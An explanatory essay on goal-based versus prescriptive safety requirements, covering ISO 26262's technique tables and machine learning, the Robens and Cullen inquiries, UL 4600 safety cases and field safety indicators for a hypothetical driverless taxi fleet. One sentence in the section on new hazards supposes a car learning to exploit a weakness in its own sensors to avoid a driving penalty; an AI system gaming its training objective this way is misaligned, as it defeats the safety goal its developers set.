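# Goal-based and prescriptive requirements: which safety standards survive technical change?

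## What is a goal-based requirement?

Safety rules for machines, buildings and software are broadly either goal-based or prescriptive. A goal-based requirement states what a developer must achieve or show and leaves the method to the developer, while a prescriptive requirement states the method, design or process step the developer must use. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Bishop, Penny and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A goal-based rule requires the owner to stop people falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. Under the goal-based rule, the owner may put up a rail, plant a thick hedge or move the footpath inland, but must then persuade an inspector that the choice works. Under the prescriptive rule, the inspector only has to check that the rail is there and is the right height.

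Two of the four authors worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which was then drafting a goal-based rule for air traffic control software, and two for the safety consultancy Adelard. They first argued that prescription shifts responsibility from the owner to the rule-maker. If the law requires a rail and somebody falls anyway, the owner has complied, and whoever wrote the rule is to blame. They also argued that prescriptive rules record the best practice of the time they were written, and so become outdated as practice changes. This second problem matters most where engineers change their methods faster than officials can rewrite rules, as with driverless vehicles and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

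### Why two labels are too few

Suppose a regulator requires a chemical company to analyse its risks and run a safety management programme. The rule seems goal-based because the company can choose its own valves, alarms and shift patterns, but it also seems prescriptive because the company can't replace the analysis with something else. Some professionals call such a rule "performance-based", while others use that term only for limits on measurable results, such as a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions.

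To clear up this confusion, the US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) replaces the usual labels with two distinctions. A rule can require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and it can address one contributor to the danger (the micro level) or the danger as a whole (the macro level). Combining these distinctions gives four types of rule.

| Type | What the rule commands | Example |
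|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | An action against one contributor to the danger | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel |
| Micro-ends | A result at one point on the way to harm | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time |
| Macro-means | An action that makes managers examine the whole danger | Set up and run a safety management programme |
| Macro-ends | Avoidance of the harm itself | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

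American car regulation sets some requirements for individual factors and others for overall results. To reduce crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets hundreds of separate standards, each aimed at one contributing factor such as lighting, braking or stability. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer choose the weight, engine size and aerodynamics of its cars.

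In this scheme, the one-metre rail requirement is micro-means and the bare duty to stop people falling is macro-ends. Under a bare duty, the penalty comes only after somebody has fallen. Where an accident could be catastrophic, regulators usually also require the developer to show in advance that the system will meet the goal. That extra duty changes the requirement's type, and the committee classed both "goal-based regulation" and "safety case regulation" as macro-means, though it called its mapping of common labels loose.

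The classification is partly right, because a goal-based standard of this kind still prescribes an activity, which is justifying the design. If such a standard outlasts technical change, it is because methods of justifying a design become outdated more slowly than design methods do.

In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the committee's findings to American pipeline advisers, Coglianese (2019) pointed out that a rule that states a goal is no more flexible than a rule that states the means if only one method can currently achieve that goal. The goal-based rule becomes more flexible if a second method later becomes available.

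Real standards seldom fit a single type. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires developers to produce a safety case and certain records, such as a hazard log, but lets them follow any reasonable design process. It is therefore mostly macro-means, with some micro-means. It is hardly ends-based because, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it contains no pass or fail criteria for safety.

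ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, leans towards micro-means because it specifies the stages of a safety process and the documents that developers must produce. But *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* notes that compliance also requires a safety case for the particular product.

DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, is harder to classify as goal-based or prescriptive. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, counts 71 objectives in it for the most critical software. Some of these are detailed results, such as software requirements that correctly reflect those of the wider aircraft system, but the guidance also specifies the reviews, tests and plans developers must use to achieve them. It does allow "alternative methods" if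 the developer can explain why they meet the safety objectives.

These placings are provisional, because a reader who gave more weight to other clauses could change any of them. Whole regulatory systems are just as mixed. Coglianese's committee studied pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil in the United States and the North Sea, and found that regulators used all the types in every case. The North Sea regulators had a different emphasis, but their rules were about as dense as the American ones.

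### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It has three parts. The claim is what the developer asserts. The evidence is the test results, analyses and records the developer relies on. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Rushby observes that standards and guidelines have generally specified only the evidence. The committees that wrote them presumably had an argument in mind but did not include it.

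An imaginary driverless shuttle shows how the parts join up.

- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying passengers around a university campus at up to 15 kilometres an hour.
- Argument: the engineers' hazard analysis found two ways in which the shuttle could seriously hurt someone. It could fail to stop for a person although all its parts are working, or one of its parts could break. If the developer has controlled both, the remaining risk is acceptable.
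- Subclaim A: with all parts working, the shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path.
  - Evidence: track tests with dummies by day, at night and in rain; records of six months' driving on the campus with a safety driver aboard.
- Subclaim B: if a sensor or brake fails, the shuttle still comes to a safe halt.
  - Evidence: tests in which engineers disconnect each sensor and brake circuit in turn; a design analysis showing that no single fault disables both brake circuits.

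A sceptical reviewer can attack either the evidence or the argument in this case. The evidence may be too narrow if, for example, every dummy was the size of an adult. The argument may miss a danger that neither subclaim covers, such as a passenger falling from the doorway when the shuttle pulls away from a stop. Both subclaims could then be true, with excellent evidence, and the top claim false. Rushby gives an aviation example of the same weakness. A developer who shows that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them has assumed that no other mode of operation exists.

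For this reason, a safety case offers strong grounds for its conclusion but never proof. Logicians call such reasoning inductive, and Rushby adds that they have no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, which is one reason safety cases are hard to review.

The evidence so far concerns the shuttle itself. Its developer might also offer evidence about how it was built, such as code review minutes, staff qualifications and proof that the team followed ISO 26262. Bishop and colleagues accept that compliance with a process standard is useful evidence, but expect it to need support from testing, analysis or field experience of the product. A diligent team can still build a dangerous machine. Bishop and colleagues want to move from documenting how hard people have tried to providing evidence of how the system behaves.

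They also separate direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which gives reason to trust the direct evidence. The distance between the stopped shuttle and each dummy is direct evidence for subclaim A, and calibration records for the instruments that measured it are backing evidence. Their air traffic rule, SW01, contained a separate objective that all the evidence must come from a known version of the software. If the shuttle's engineers install an update after the track tests, the version they tested is no longer the one that will carry passengers.

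Product evidence also has limits. Bishop and colleagues say that testing can convincingly support a reliability claim only up to about 100,000 hours between failures, or about eleven years of continuous running. For the most serious risks, SW01 therefore called for a second, independent argument with its own evidence.

### Robens and Cullen

The British preference for goal-based requirements owes much to two inquiries. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. According to Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022), the committee found nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, and regulations had recently taken an average of five years to go from first draft to final issue. In five out of every six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken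 a specific rule. The committee took this as a sign that detailed rules about machinery and ventilation missed human and organisational causes. The figure could also mean that the rules worked, since effective rules would leave few accidents of the kind they cover.

The committee's 1972 report recommended a single statute setting out broad duties, supported by regulations, with voluntary codes of practice replacing regulations wherever possible. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. The Trades Union Congress had warned the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties.

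Several industries had developed forerunners of the safety case, and Rushby credits the Robens report with giving the idea impetus. The explicit argument at its centre came from the British nuclear industry, which had written safety cases for its reactor designs as narratives since the 1950s. In the late 1970s, Britain considered an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, even for emergency shutdown. The structured safety case developed in response to this change in technology, because engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative and began to require an explicit argument linking evidence to goals.

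The second inquiry followed the July 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. The energy secretary told Parliament that Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, had identified poor communication and weak management control as the underlying causes (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the fire. Vielvoye (1990) reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that Cullen judged their inspections superficial, and that he criticised the regulations for imposing solutions instead of objectives, falling behind the technology, and encouraging operators to put compliance ahead of wider thinking about safety.

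Cullen mainly recommended that each operator submit a safety case, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. New regulations should mostly set goals, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. The regulations that put the main proposals into law took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. Rushby reports that within a decade reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%. Responsibility for offshore safety had also moved to a different regulator in that period, and operators had fitted new emergency valves, so the fall is weak evidence that setting goals itself reduced accidents.

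### Standards, regulations and certificates

A regulation required offshore operators to write a safety case. Regulations are legally binding. A voluntary standard, such as UL 4600, is one that a private body publishes and that companies may adopt or ignore, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A certificate records a decision that a particular product or organisation has met a stated set of requirements.

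Civil aviation uses all three, and Rushby describes how they connect. The American regulation on aircraft systems is less than a page long and does not mention software. In essence, it requires that failures with very serious consequences be very rare and that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. DO-178C comes from RTCA, an advisory body whose committees draw on volunteers from the aviation community. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, meaning one way to meet the goal. When a manufacturer applies for a certificate for a new type of aircraft, the FAA consults the manufacturer and establishes which regulations apply. The manufacturer then proposes how to comply.

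In this arrangement the law sets the goal and a separate document describes the methods, so engineers can revise the methods without changing the law. But a goal can also last merely because it is vague. A duty to keep people safe will never need amending, but its wording alone is not enough to tell whether a given machine complies. A useful comparison must therefore consider which kind of requirement developers and inspectors can still use after the methods change, and what burdens that durability places on them, as well as whether the requirement stays in law.

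## How does a standard that names methods go out of date?

The first edition of ISO 26262, the car standard introduced above, dates from 2011, and its software requirements are designed for programs that people write or generate from design models. Car makers have since adopted machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing instructions, for tasks such as recognising pedestrians and road signs. A trained neural network is a very large set of numerical weights, which a reviewer can't read through like code.

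### The technique tables in Part 6

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. For most stages of development, it lists techniques in tables and grades them by integrity level, from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest. Developers work out the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's table on how software should handle errors. Two plus signs mean a method is "highly recommended", one means it is "recommended", and a circle means there is no recommendation for or against it.

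| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to protect the important ones. Independent parallel redundancy can mean running differently written software side by side. The table gives the developer of an ASIL A system no reason to pay for this redundancy, but the developer of an ASIL D system should prefer it and must justify whatever combination of techniques it chooses.

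Both editions of Part 6, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), let a developer use a technique that isn't in the tables after explaining how it meets the requirement that the table supports. But where a table offers alternatives, a rationale based on the listed techniques is sufficient, so a developer who uses them can point to the list instead of having to build a separate argument and convince an assessor. When a table is outdated, developers can therefore still use new technology, but they have to justify each departure without the table's support.

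### Machine learning and the tables

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo counted 75 techniques in the first edition of Part 6. Of these, 34 concern single software units and 41 concern the architecture that joins them. They assumed that a car maker would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture in the ordinary way. They then sorted the unit-level techniques by whether an engineer could apply them to a learned component.

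Some techniques applied to neural networks without change. Most were black-box techniques, which examine a component through its inputs and outputs, so its internal workings don't matter. An engineer can test a neural network at the edges of its permitted input range just as they would test a program. A few techniques that involve a component's internals also applied. In fault injection, for example, engineers damage a component on purpose to see what happens, and they can do this to a network by breaking links or changing weights at random.

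Other techniques needed adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers follow a program's logic step by step, which they can't do directly with a network. The remaining techniques, about 40% of the 34 at the unit level, were so specific to code that they didn't apply to a learned component. The share was about the same among the recommended and highly recommended techniques.

A significant part of the standard still applied directly, and highly recommended techniques were relatively likely to still apply. But Salay and colleagues warned that most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied did so at the lower integrity levels. The tables were therefore least useful where the risk was greatest. Deciding which techniques still applied also took judgement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), a longer clause-by-clause study, suggested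 that engineers might adapt even code-specific checks, such as control flow analysis, to some types of model.

### Four ways of ageing

The 40% figure measures only the most visible way the tables aged, where a named technique has no counterpart in the new technology. One rule in Part 6 is "no multiple use of variable names", because using one name for two purposes invites confusion that can hide bugs. A neural network has no variable names to reuse, so the rule is still correct for programs but doesn't help with networks. Engineers notice this kind of ageing at once because they reach a line in the table that they can't carry out.

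A standard can also go out of date when a hidden assumption fails, which is harder to notice. Part 6 assumes that developers can specify completely what each component must do, and then check every stage of the design against that specification. Nobody has a complete specification of a pedestrian, though Salay and Czarnecki tried some partial ones. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair. Anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but that rule doesn't exclude dogs or dustbins. Engineers train a model on examples because they can't write the full rule, and the examples are always incomplete.

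To estimate how much of Part 6 engineers could still use, Salay and Czarnecki scored the techniques it lists for verification (checking the design and code, for instance by inspection) and for testing (running the software). At each of the four integrity levels, a technique earned one point if Part 6 recommended it and two if Part 6 highly recommended it. They divided the points for the techniques that engineers could still use by the points for all the techniques, then averaged the results over the four levels.

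| Situation | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people can't interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems, a combination the researchers did not score. They also found a conflict over test results. Part 6 treats every failed test as serious at every integrity level, because programmers can correct any software error they know about, but a learned component normally gets some test cases wrong, as its developers expect.

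Part 6 also assumes a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function, and end-to-end learning removes that hierarchy. In an end-to-end driving system, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, without separately designed parts for finding the lane or planning the path. Salay and colleagues concluded that such a system no longer has software units in the conventional sense. Engineers may find regions of the network that seem to do separate jobs, but this structure emerges from training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. Treating the whole network as one unit doesn't solve the problem, because Part 6 limits the size of components. The 40% figure therefore can't be applied to end-to-end driving. Engineers could still test the complete vehicle, but they couldn't use many of the techniques for examining individual components,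 because the network has no stable ones.

The integrity levels also depend on the assumption that somebody is driving. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions. The developer of a driverless car could give every hazard the worst controllability rating, but the rating would then no longer separate hazards that a backup system can handle from those it can't. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless truck company Torc Robotics, propose also measuring how reliably the vehicle can hand over to its backup system and reach a safe state in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

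New technology can also bring hazards that the standard does not mention. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, but an automated steering system can lead to a crash without any part malfunctioning. A driver who trusts the system too much may stop watching the road, and one who seldom steers may lose the skill to take over. The standard does require developers to address foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this too simple, since a driver can lose skill without misusing anything. They did not count every new kind of machine learning failure as a gap. For example, a car might learn to avoid a penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its own sensors. The existing rules on faults cover this failure because engineers can trace it to a faulty training objective.

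Finally, an old rule can hinder a better method. The design table in Part 6 includes "no recursions", meaning that a function must not call itself. This is sensible for a small car computer programmed in C, because repeated self-calls can exhaust the memory. But functional programming, an established alternative style, relies heavily on recursion, and many of its languages have ways to limit the memory used. Salay and colleagues observed that the tables' bias towards languages such as C and Java makes functional programming hard to accept, even when machine learning is not involved. A developer may still offer a rationale for using recursion, so the rule discourages functional programming but does not ban it.

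New rules can have the same effect. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, and Salay and Czarnecki later proposed that developers must use ordinary programming wherever it could acceptably meet the safety requirement. Both proposals were cautious responses to an immature technology. But if learned systems later proved safer than programmed ones, both would favour the less safe design until somebody revised them.

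### Would it help to state the intent?

Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO should specify techniques by their intent and maturity instead of by their details. The rule on variable names exists to make code clear, so that people can find mistakes in it and trust it. The standard could therefore require "accepted clarity increasing techniques" and let the developer choose them.

This wording works for a C programmer, who would look up the accepted techniques and work much as before. C has published coding rules, and the 2018 edition of Part 6 gives one set, MISRA C, as an example. An engineer training a neural network would get less help, because "accepted" assumes that the profession has agreed on some techniques.

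The first edition of Part 6 allows a partial test of the idea, because it already stated intents. The requirement above its design table calls for properties such as simplicity, readability, robustness and testability, and the table lists ten principles for achieving these. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki judged that the properties still mattered for machine learning but that the ten principles applied poorly. They found no generally accepted principles to replace them, so engineers still had the intent but no agreed way to achieve it.

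The remedy worked better for test coverage. Part 6 names three measures of how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements run at least once. Researchers had proposed counterparts for neural networks, including neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests have activated. Salay and Czarnecki thought such measures could serve the original purpose. Knowing that purpose and having a candidate method gives an engineer a starting point, though tests that activate every neuron could still leave out people in wheelchairs.

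Standards writers also have to choose how general to make the stated intent. Distinct variable names make code clearer, clear code helps reviewers find bugs, and finding bugs gives people grounds to think the car is safe. A requirement for clarity could become outdated if engineers found a reliable way to show that an unreadable network is safe. A requirement to give grounds for thinking the car safe would last longer, but it is as vague as a bare duty to keep people safe. The more general the stated intent, the more detail has to come from elsewhere, such as separate guidance or the developer's own argument.

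### How ISO filled the gap

ISO left the 2018 tables in place and published further documents alongside them. ISO 21448:2022 addresses many of the missing hazards. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns danger from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a fault-free camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse. But Salay and Czarnecki examined the plans for this standard in 2018 and noted that it dealt with hazards and vehicle-level tests, and did not set requirements for software development as Part 6 does.

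ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals more directly with the software. Its introduction (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024) explains that detailed requirements are "not possible" because uses of AI vary so widely and the state of the art changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on helping developers create an assurance argument for each project, much like a safety case for the AI parts of a vehicle. It also adapts ISO 26262 to machine learning, and one annex analyses the gaps. The subcommittee that prepared the 2018 edition of Part 6, including its tables, also prepared this document and chose a different approach for AI.

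Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how this works for an imagined system that detects stop signs. To meet the safety requirements, the system must correctly detect a sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developer turns such requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, which the system must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs.

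The developer must then show that the training data are suitable. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads and the car will drive in Britain, so the developer removes images of signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones. The developer then picks a type of neural network, records the reasons and tests it in simulated haze, where it meets the required score until the haze reaches a certain density. The record of each step becomes evidence for a claim in the assurance argument.

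ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of AI technology to the developer, who must justify it. A developer who switches to a better network must write a new justification and gather new evidence, but the requirement can stay the same. Some old assumptions remain, however. According to Hawkins, developers must still plan to integrate AI components hierarchically, which may suit an end-to-end network as badly as the older rules did.

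ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers automated driving systems as a whole. ISO describes one of its annexes as applying ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems, which connects it to the same kind of assurance argument. It is less clear whether ISO 21448 and the rest of ISO/TS 5083 themselves require such an argument.

ISO 26262 itself requires a safety case, but this did not keep the standard from going out of date. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the safety case has to show that the developer followed the steps of the safety process with adequate rigour, and much of the evidence for that comes from the techniques the standard lists. When a technique stopped fitting the technology, the safety case lost the evidence that technique had provided.

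ISO has been slow to revise the tables. The second edition appeared in December 2018, a year after the first Waterloo study, and its foreword does not list machine learning among the main changes. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and now lists it as current but due for revision. *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of that revision to October 2024. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) includes AI among the topics for the third edition and puts publication in 2027 at the earliest. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. The draft still excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so developers will continue to need ISO 21448 or something like it.

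### The case for naming methods

A small supplier building its first safety-related controller may have no one who has investigated a serious software failure. The tables in Part 6 give that supplier a list of precautions that experienced engineers thought worthwhile, graded by how much is at stake. A standard that set only a goal would leave the supplier to work out those precautions itself, perhaps after an accident. The list also makes the paperwork easier, because the supplier can base its rationale on techniques the standard already recognises.

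Many named methods have also lasted. ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers back to Part 6 for ways to choose test cases, including boundary value analysis, which Salay and colleagues had found directly applicable. It also has annexes that list design measures and performance metrics for machine learning. These annexes are informative, so developers can learn from them without having to follow every entry. This keeps much of the benefit of a list and makes an outdated entry less harmful.

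The defence is weaker on how much safety the tables add. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to reduce the risk from software failures to an acceptable level, and does not focus on measuring the resulting error rate. An engineer can therefore follow the tables without learning how much each technique contributed to safety.

A committee also can't write down good practice until engineers have learned it from experience. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki found that most good practice in machine learning was still undocumented and that engineers had not agreed on it. A mandatory table written then would have turned early guesses into requirements. The argument for naming methods is therefore stronger where engineers have used them long enough to know which ones work than where the methods are still changing.

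## How does UL 4600 set requirements without naming a method?

The idea for UL 4600 came out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after a prototype Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Developers of driverless vehicles had not agreed on which sensors to use or how to build and test the software, so UL had no settled practice to write down. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer and the standard's lead technical contributor, explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL was standardising the safety case and not the product. Developers can choose their own sensors, computers and logic, but they must follow UL's rules when they explain why the vehicle is safe.

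Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) responds to the worry that UL had acted too early and would lock in outdated technology. It answers that the standard requires no particular technology and only provides a way to judge whether the explanation of a vehicle's safety is credible. Koopman also had a precedent for this design in medical devices, where a similar standard for infusion pumps helps designers avoid overlooking possible hazards.

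A driverless car may face very many hazards, each so rare that engineers will not see most of them before launch. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says ISO 21448 is based on the assumption that developers can deal with enough hazards before release to make the risk reasonable. UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty at launch and requires developers to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road.

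### What the safety case must cover

UL 4600 calls the thing under assessment the "item" because a driverless car's safety may depend on things outside the car. The third edition's scope includes infrastructure, services and support processes (UL, 2023). A cloud-based route planner is part of the item if it helps control the vehicle. The safety case must cover the item's whole life, from the collection of design data through testing, maintenance and software updates to retirement. It must also address misleading sensor data, inaccurate simulations, biased training data and mistakes by passengers, mechanics and pedestrians.

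UL 4600 covers some very difficult situations. In one of UL's examples, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, the traffic lights have lost power, and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. The developer has to consider every listed topic and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, but does not have to build a car that can handle a scene like this. Developers will often make that argument by narrowing the operational design domain, the set of conditions the vehicle is meant to operate in.

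A developer who narrows the domain must also argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a car that is not meant to drive in snow. Unforecast snow can still start during a trip, so the safety case has to cover it. The developer argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and provides evidence that snow is rare enough in that location that these occasional stops add only an acceptable risk.

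UL 4600 has no pass mark and sets no acceptable level of risk. UL treats the risk that society should accept as a legal and policy matter, and leaves out ethical questions such as how to compare the severity of different accidents. Human supervision is also out of scope. If engineers design a car to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, and it gives only three, the safety case should address that fault. Whether ten seconds is long enough is a matter for another standard. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

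### One clause from top to bottom

Chapters 5 to 17, the core of UL 4600, set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses. Each clause states a requirement, and most of the detail is in the prompt elements listed below it, which are items the safety case must or should consider. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists four grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A fifth label, "pitfall", marks mistakes to avoid.

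Clause 8.4.1 covers perception, the part of the system that turns sensor readings into a picture of the vehicle's surroundings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the clause as it appears in the public voting draft (UL, 2019), which is almost identical to the first edition. The developer must support the claim that perception performs acceptably, and the support must include at least two measurements. The false negative rate is how often the system misses an object that is there, and the false positive rate is how often it reports one that isn't. The developer may add "other relevant metrics", which could include errors in estimating how fast a pedestrian is walking.

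Requiring both rates makes sense because a developer can easily improve one at the expense of the other. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every shadow will miss very few people, but the car will keep braking needlessly and other drivers may run into it. The clause does not set a limit for either rate or a method for measuring it, so the developer has to choose and defend the tests and the target.

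In other chapters, for example, a "required" prompt element calls for monitoring in service where the evidence concerns conditions that are difficult to reproduce. A "highly recommended" one is to add up the risks from all the hazards of the item. Koopman and Widen contrast this with the usual practice in the car industry, where engineers assess hazards one at a time and call the system safe if no single hazard is unreasonable. A system with many small risks could pass that test even if its total risk were large.

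The lower grades give developers more room to depart from the list. Developers can also leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle, so the maker of a car without lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) need not discuss lidar faults. A developer who excludes a topic by restricting where or when the car drives must provide the kind of argument UL describes for snow. The two error rates in clause 8.4.1 are a minimum requirement, so a developer can't omit them just because they are expensive to measure.

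Two checks establish whether a safety case conforms. First, experts from the development team examine its technical substance in a self-assessment. UL called this a "self-audit" until *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. For clause 8.4.1, the team would ask whether the error rates were low enough and the tests realistic. The assessor would look for both rates, the test records behind them and an argument for the chosen target.

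The assessor must be independent of the work but can be employed by the same company. Koopman encourages developers to use an outside body. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements without revealing the contents of the safety case. The developer doesn't have to announce the result, and Koopman said that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

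### How field data can reopen a claim

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) distinguish indicators, which developers use to detect when a claim might be wrong, from evidence, which is generally collected before an assessment to support the claim. Both work for Edge Case Research, which developed UL 4600 with UL and sells services based on this approach.

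Lagging indicators count harm or near misses that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as the rate of sensor faults or missed detections, can warn developers before anybody is hurt. Under UL 4600, developers cannot rely on lagging indicators alone, and they are also expected to look for indicators that reveal failed assumptions. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) gives one such assumption, that the vehicle's responses to its own faults work.

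An imaginary company shows how an indicator works. It runs 100 driverless taxis in one city district at up to 50 kilometres an hour. If the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a taxi needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed. The company allows a margin and claims that its taxis detect pedestrians in clear view at least 30 metres away, except in at most 2 of every 10,000 encounters. Its indicator is the number of late detections per 10,000 encounters, and the threshold is 2.

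| Period | Encounters | Late detections | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | 50,000 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Week 1 | 140,000 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Week 6 | 140,000 | 42 | 3.0 |

The rate in week 6 is above the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 2, the fleet would average 28 late detections a week. Assuming late detections are independent, the fleet would reach 42 by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. The company must therefore treat its claim as false, even though no taxi has hit anyone.

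Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers from Volkswagen companies, say that engineers should next look for the root cause, and the company should then change the safety case, the operation of the fleet, the vehicle or all three. In this example, the engineers find that 30 of the 42 late detections involved workers in yellow clothing at a new building site. The taxis encountered these workers 2,000 times during the week, so the late detection rate was 150 per 10,000 encounters for them and about 0.9 for everyone else. Koopman and Widen warn that a system trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker as a person.

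The tests before launch were accurate, but the company had wrongly argued that the people in them resembled the people in the district. The company can immediately slow its taxis down, keep them away from the building site or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. It can then retrain the detector with pictures of workers in yellow, test the new version and add an indicator for building sites.

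The danger at a smaller building site might have gone unnoticed. With 500 encounters instead of 2,000, the workers would have accounted for about 8 late detections and everyone else for about 12. The overall rate would have been 1.4, below the threshold, although each worker would have been in just as much danger. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to give each one an indicator. A pedestrian whom the taxi never detects may also be missing from its records, unless the company checks those records against another sensor.

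Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-indicators" would flag any accident that happened without an earlier warning from the indicators lower in the safety case. The company could learn from this that its indicators were inadequate, but only after the accident. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that at launch, when all the indicators should be within their thresholds, the company has too little data to be confident that they are.

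### Changing the pedestrian detector

Koopman (2021) explains the structure of a safety case with an example about pedestrians. The main claim is "System avoids pedestrians", and the argument is that the vehicle detects people and manoeuvres to avoid them. He divides the main claim into three smaller ones: the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them.

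Suppose the taxi company claims that "the vehicle detects pedestrians well enough in its operating area". Its first taxis use a trained detector, which passes a list of nearby people to a separate planning program. The company then considers either replacing the detector with a better one or replacing both the detector and the planner with a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. The table shows how each change would affect each line of this hypothetical safety case.

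| Line of the safety case | A new detector | One network from camera to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim: the taxi avoids hitting pedestrians | Stays | Stays |
| Claim: the taxi detects pedestrians well enough in its operating area | Stays | Stays only if "detects" now means "reacts to" |
| Argument: the detector lists people in time, and the planner avoids everyone on the list | Stays | Rebuild, because the list and the planner have gone |
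| Argument: the people in the tests resemble the people in the district | Stays | Rebuild, because the tests must now also cover how people and traffic move |
| Evidence: error rates of the old detector | Worthless | Worthless |
| Evidence: tests of the planner with correct lists | Stays | Worthless |
| Evidence: results of track tests with dummies | Worthless, but engineers can repeat the tests | Worthless, but engineers can repeat the tests |
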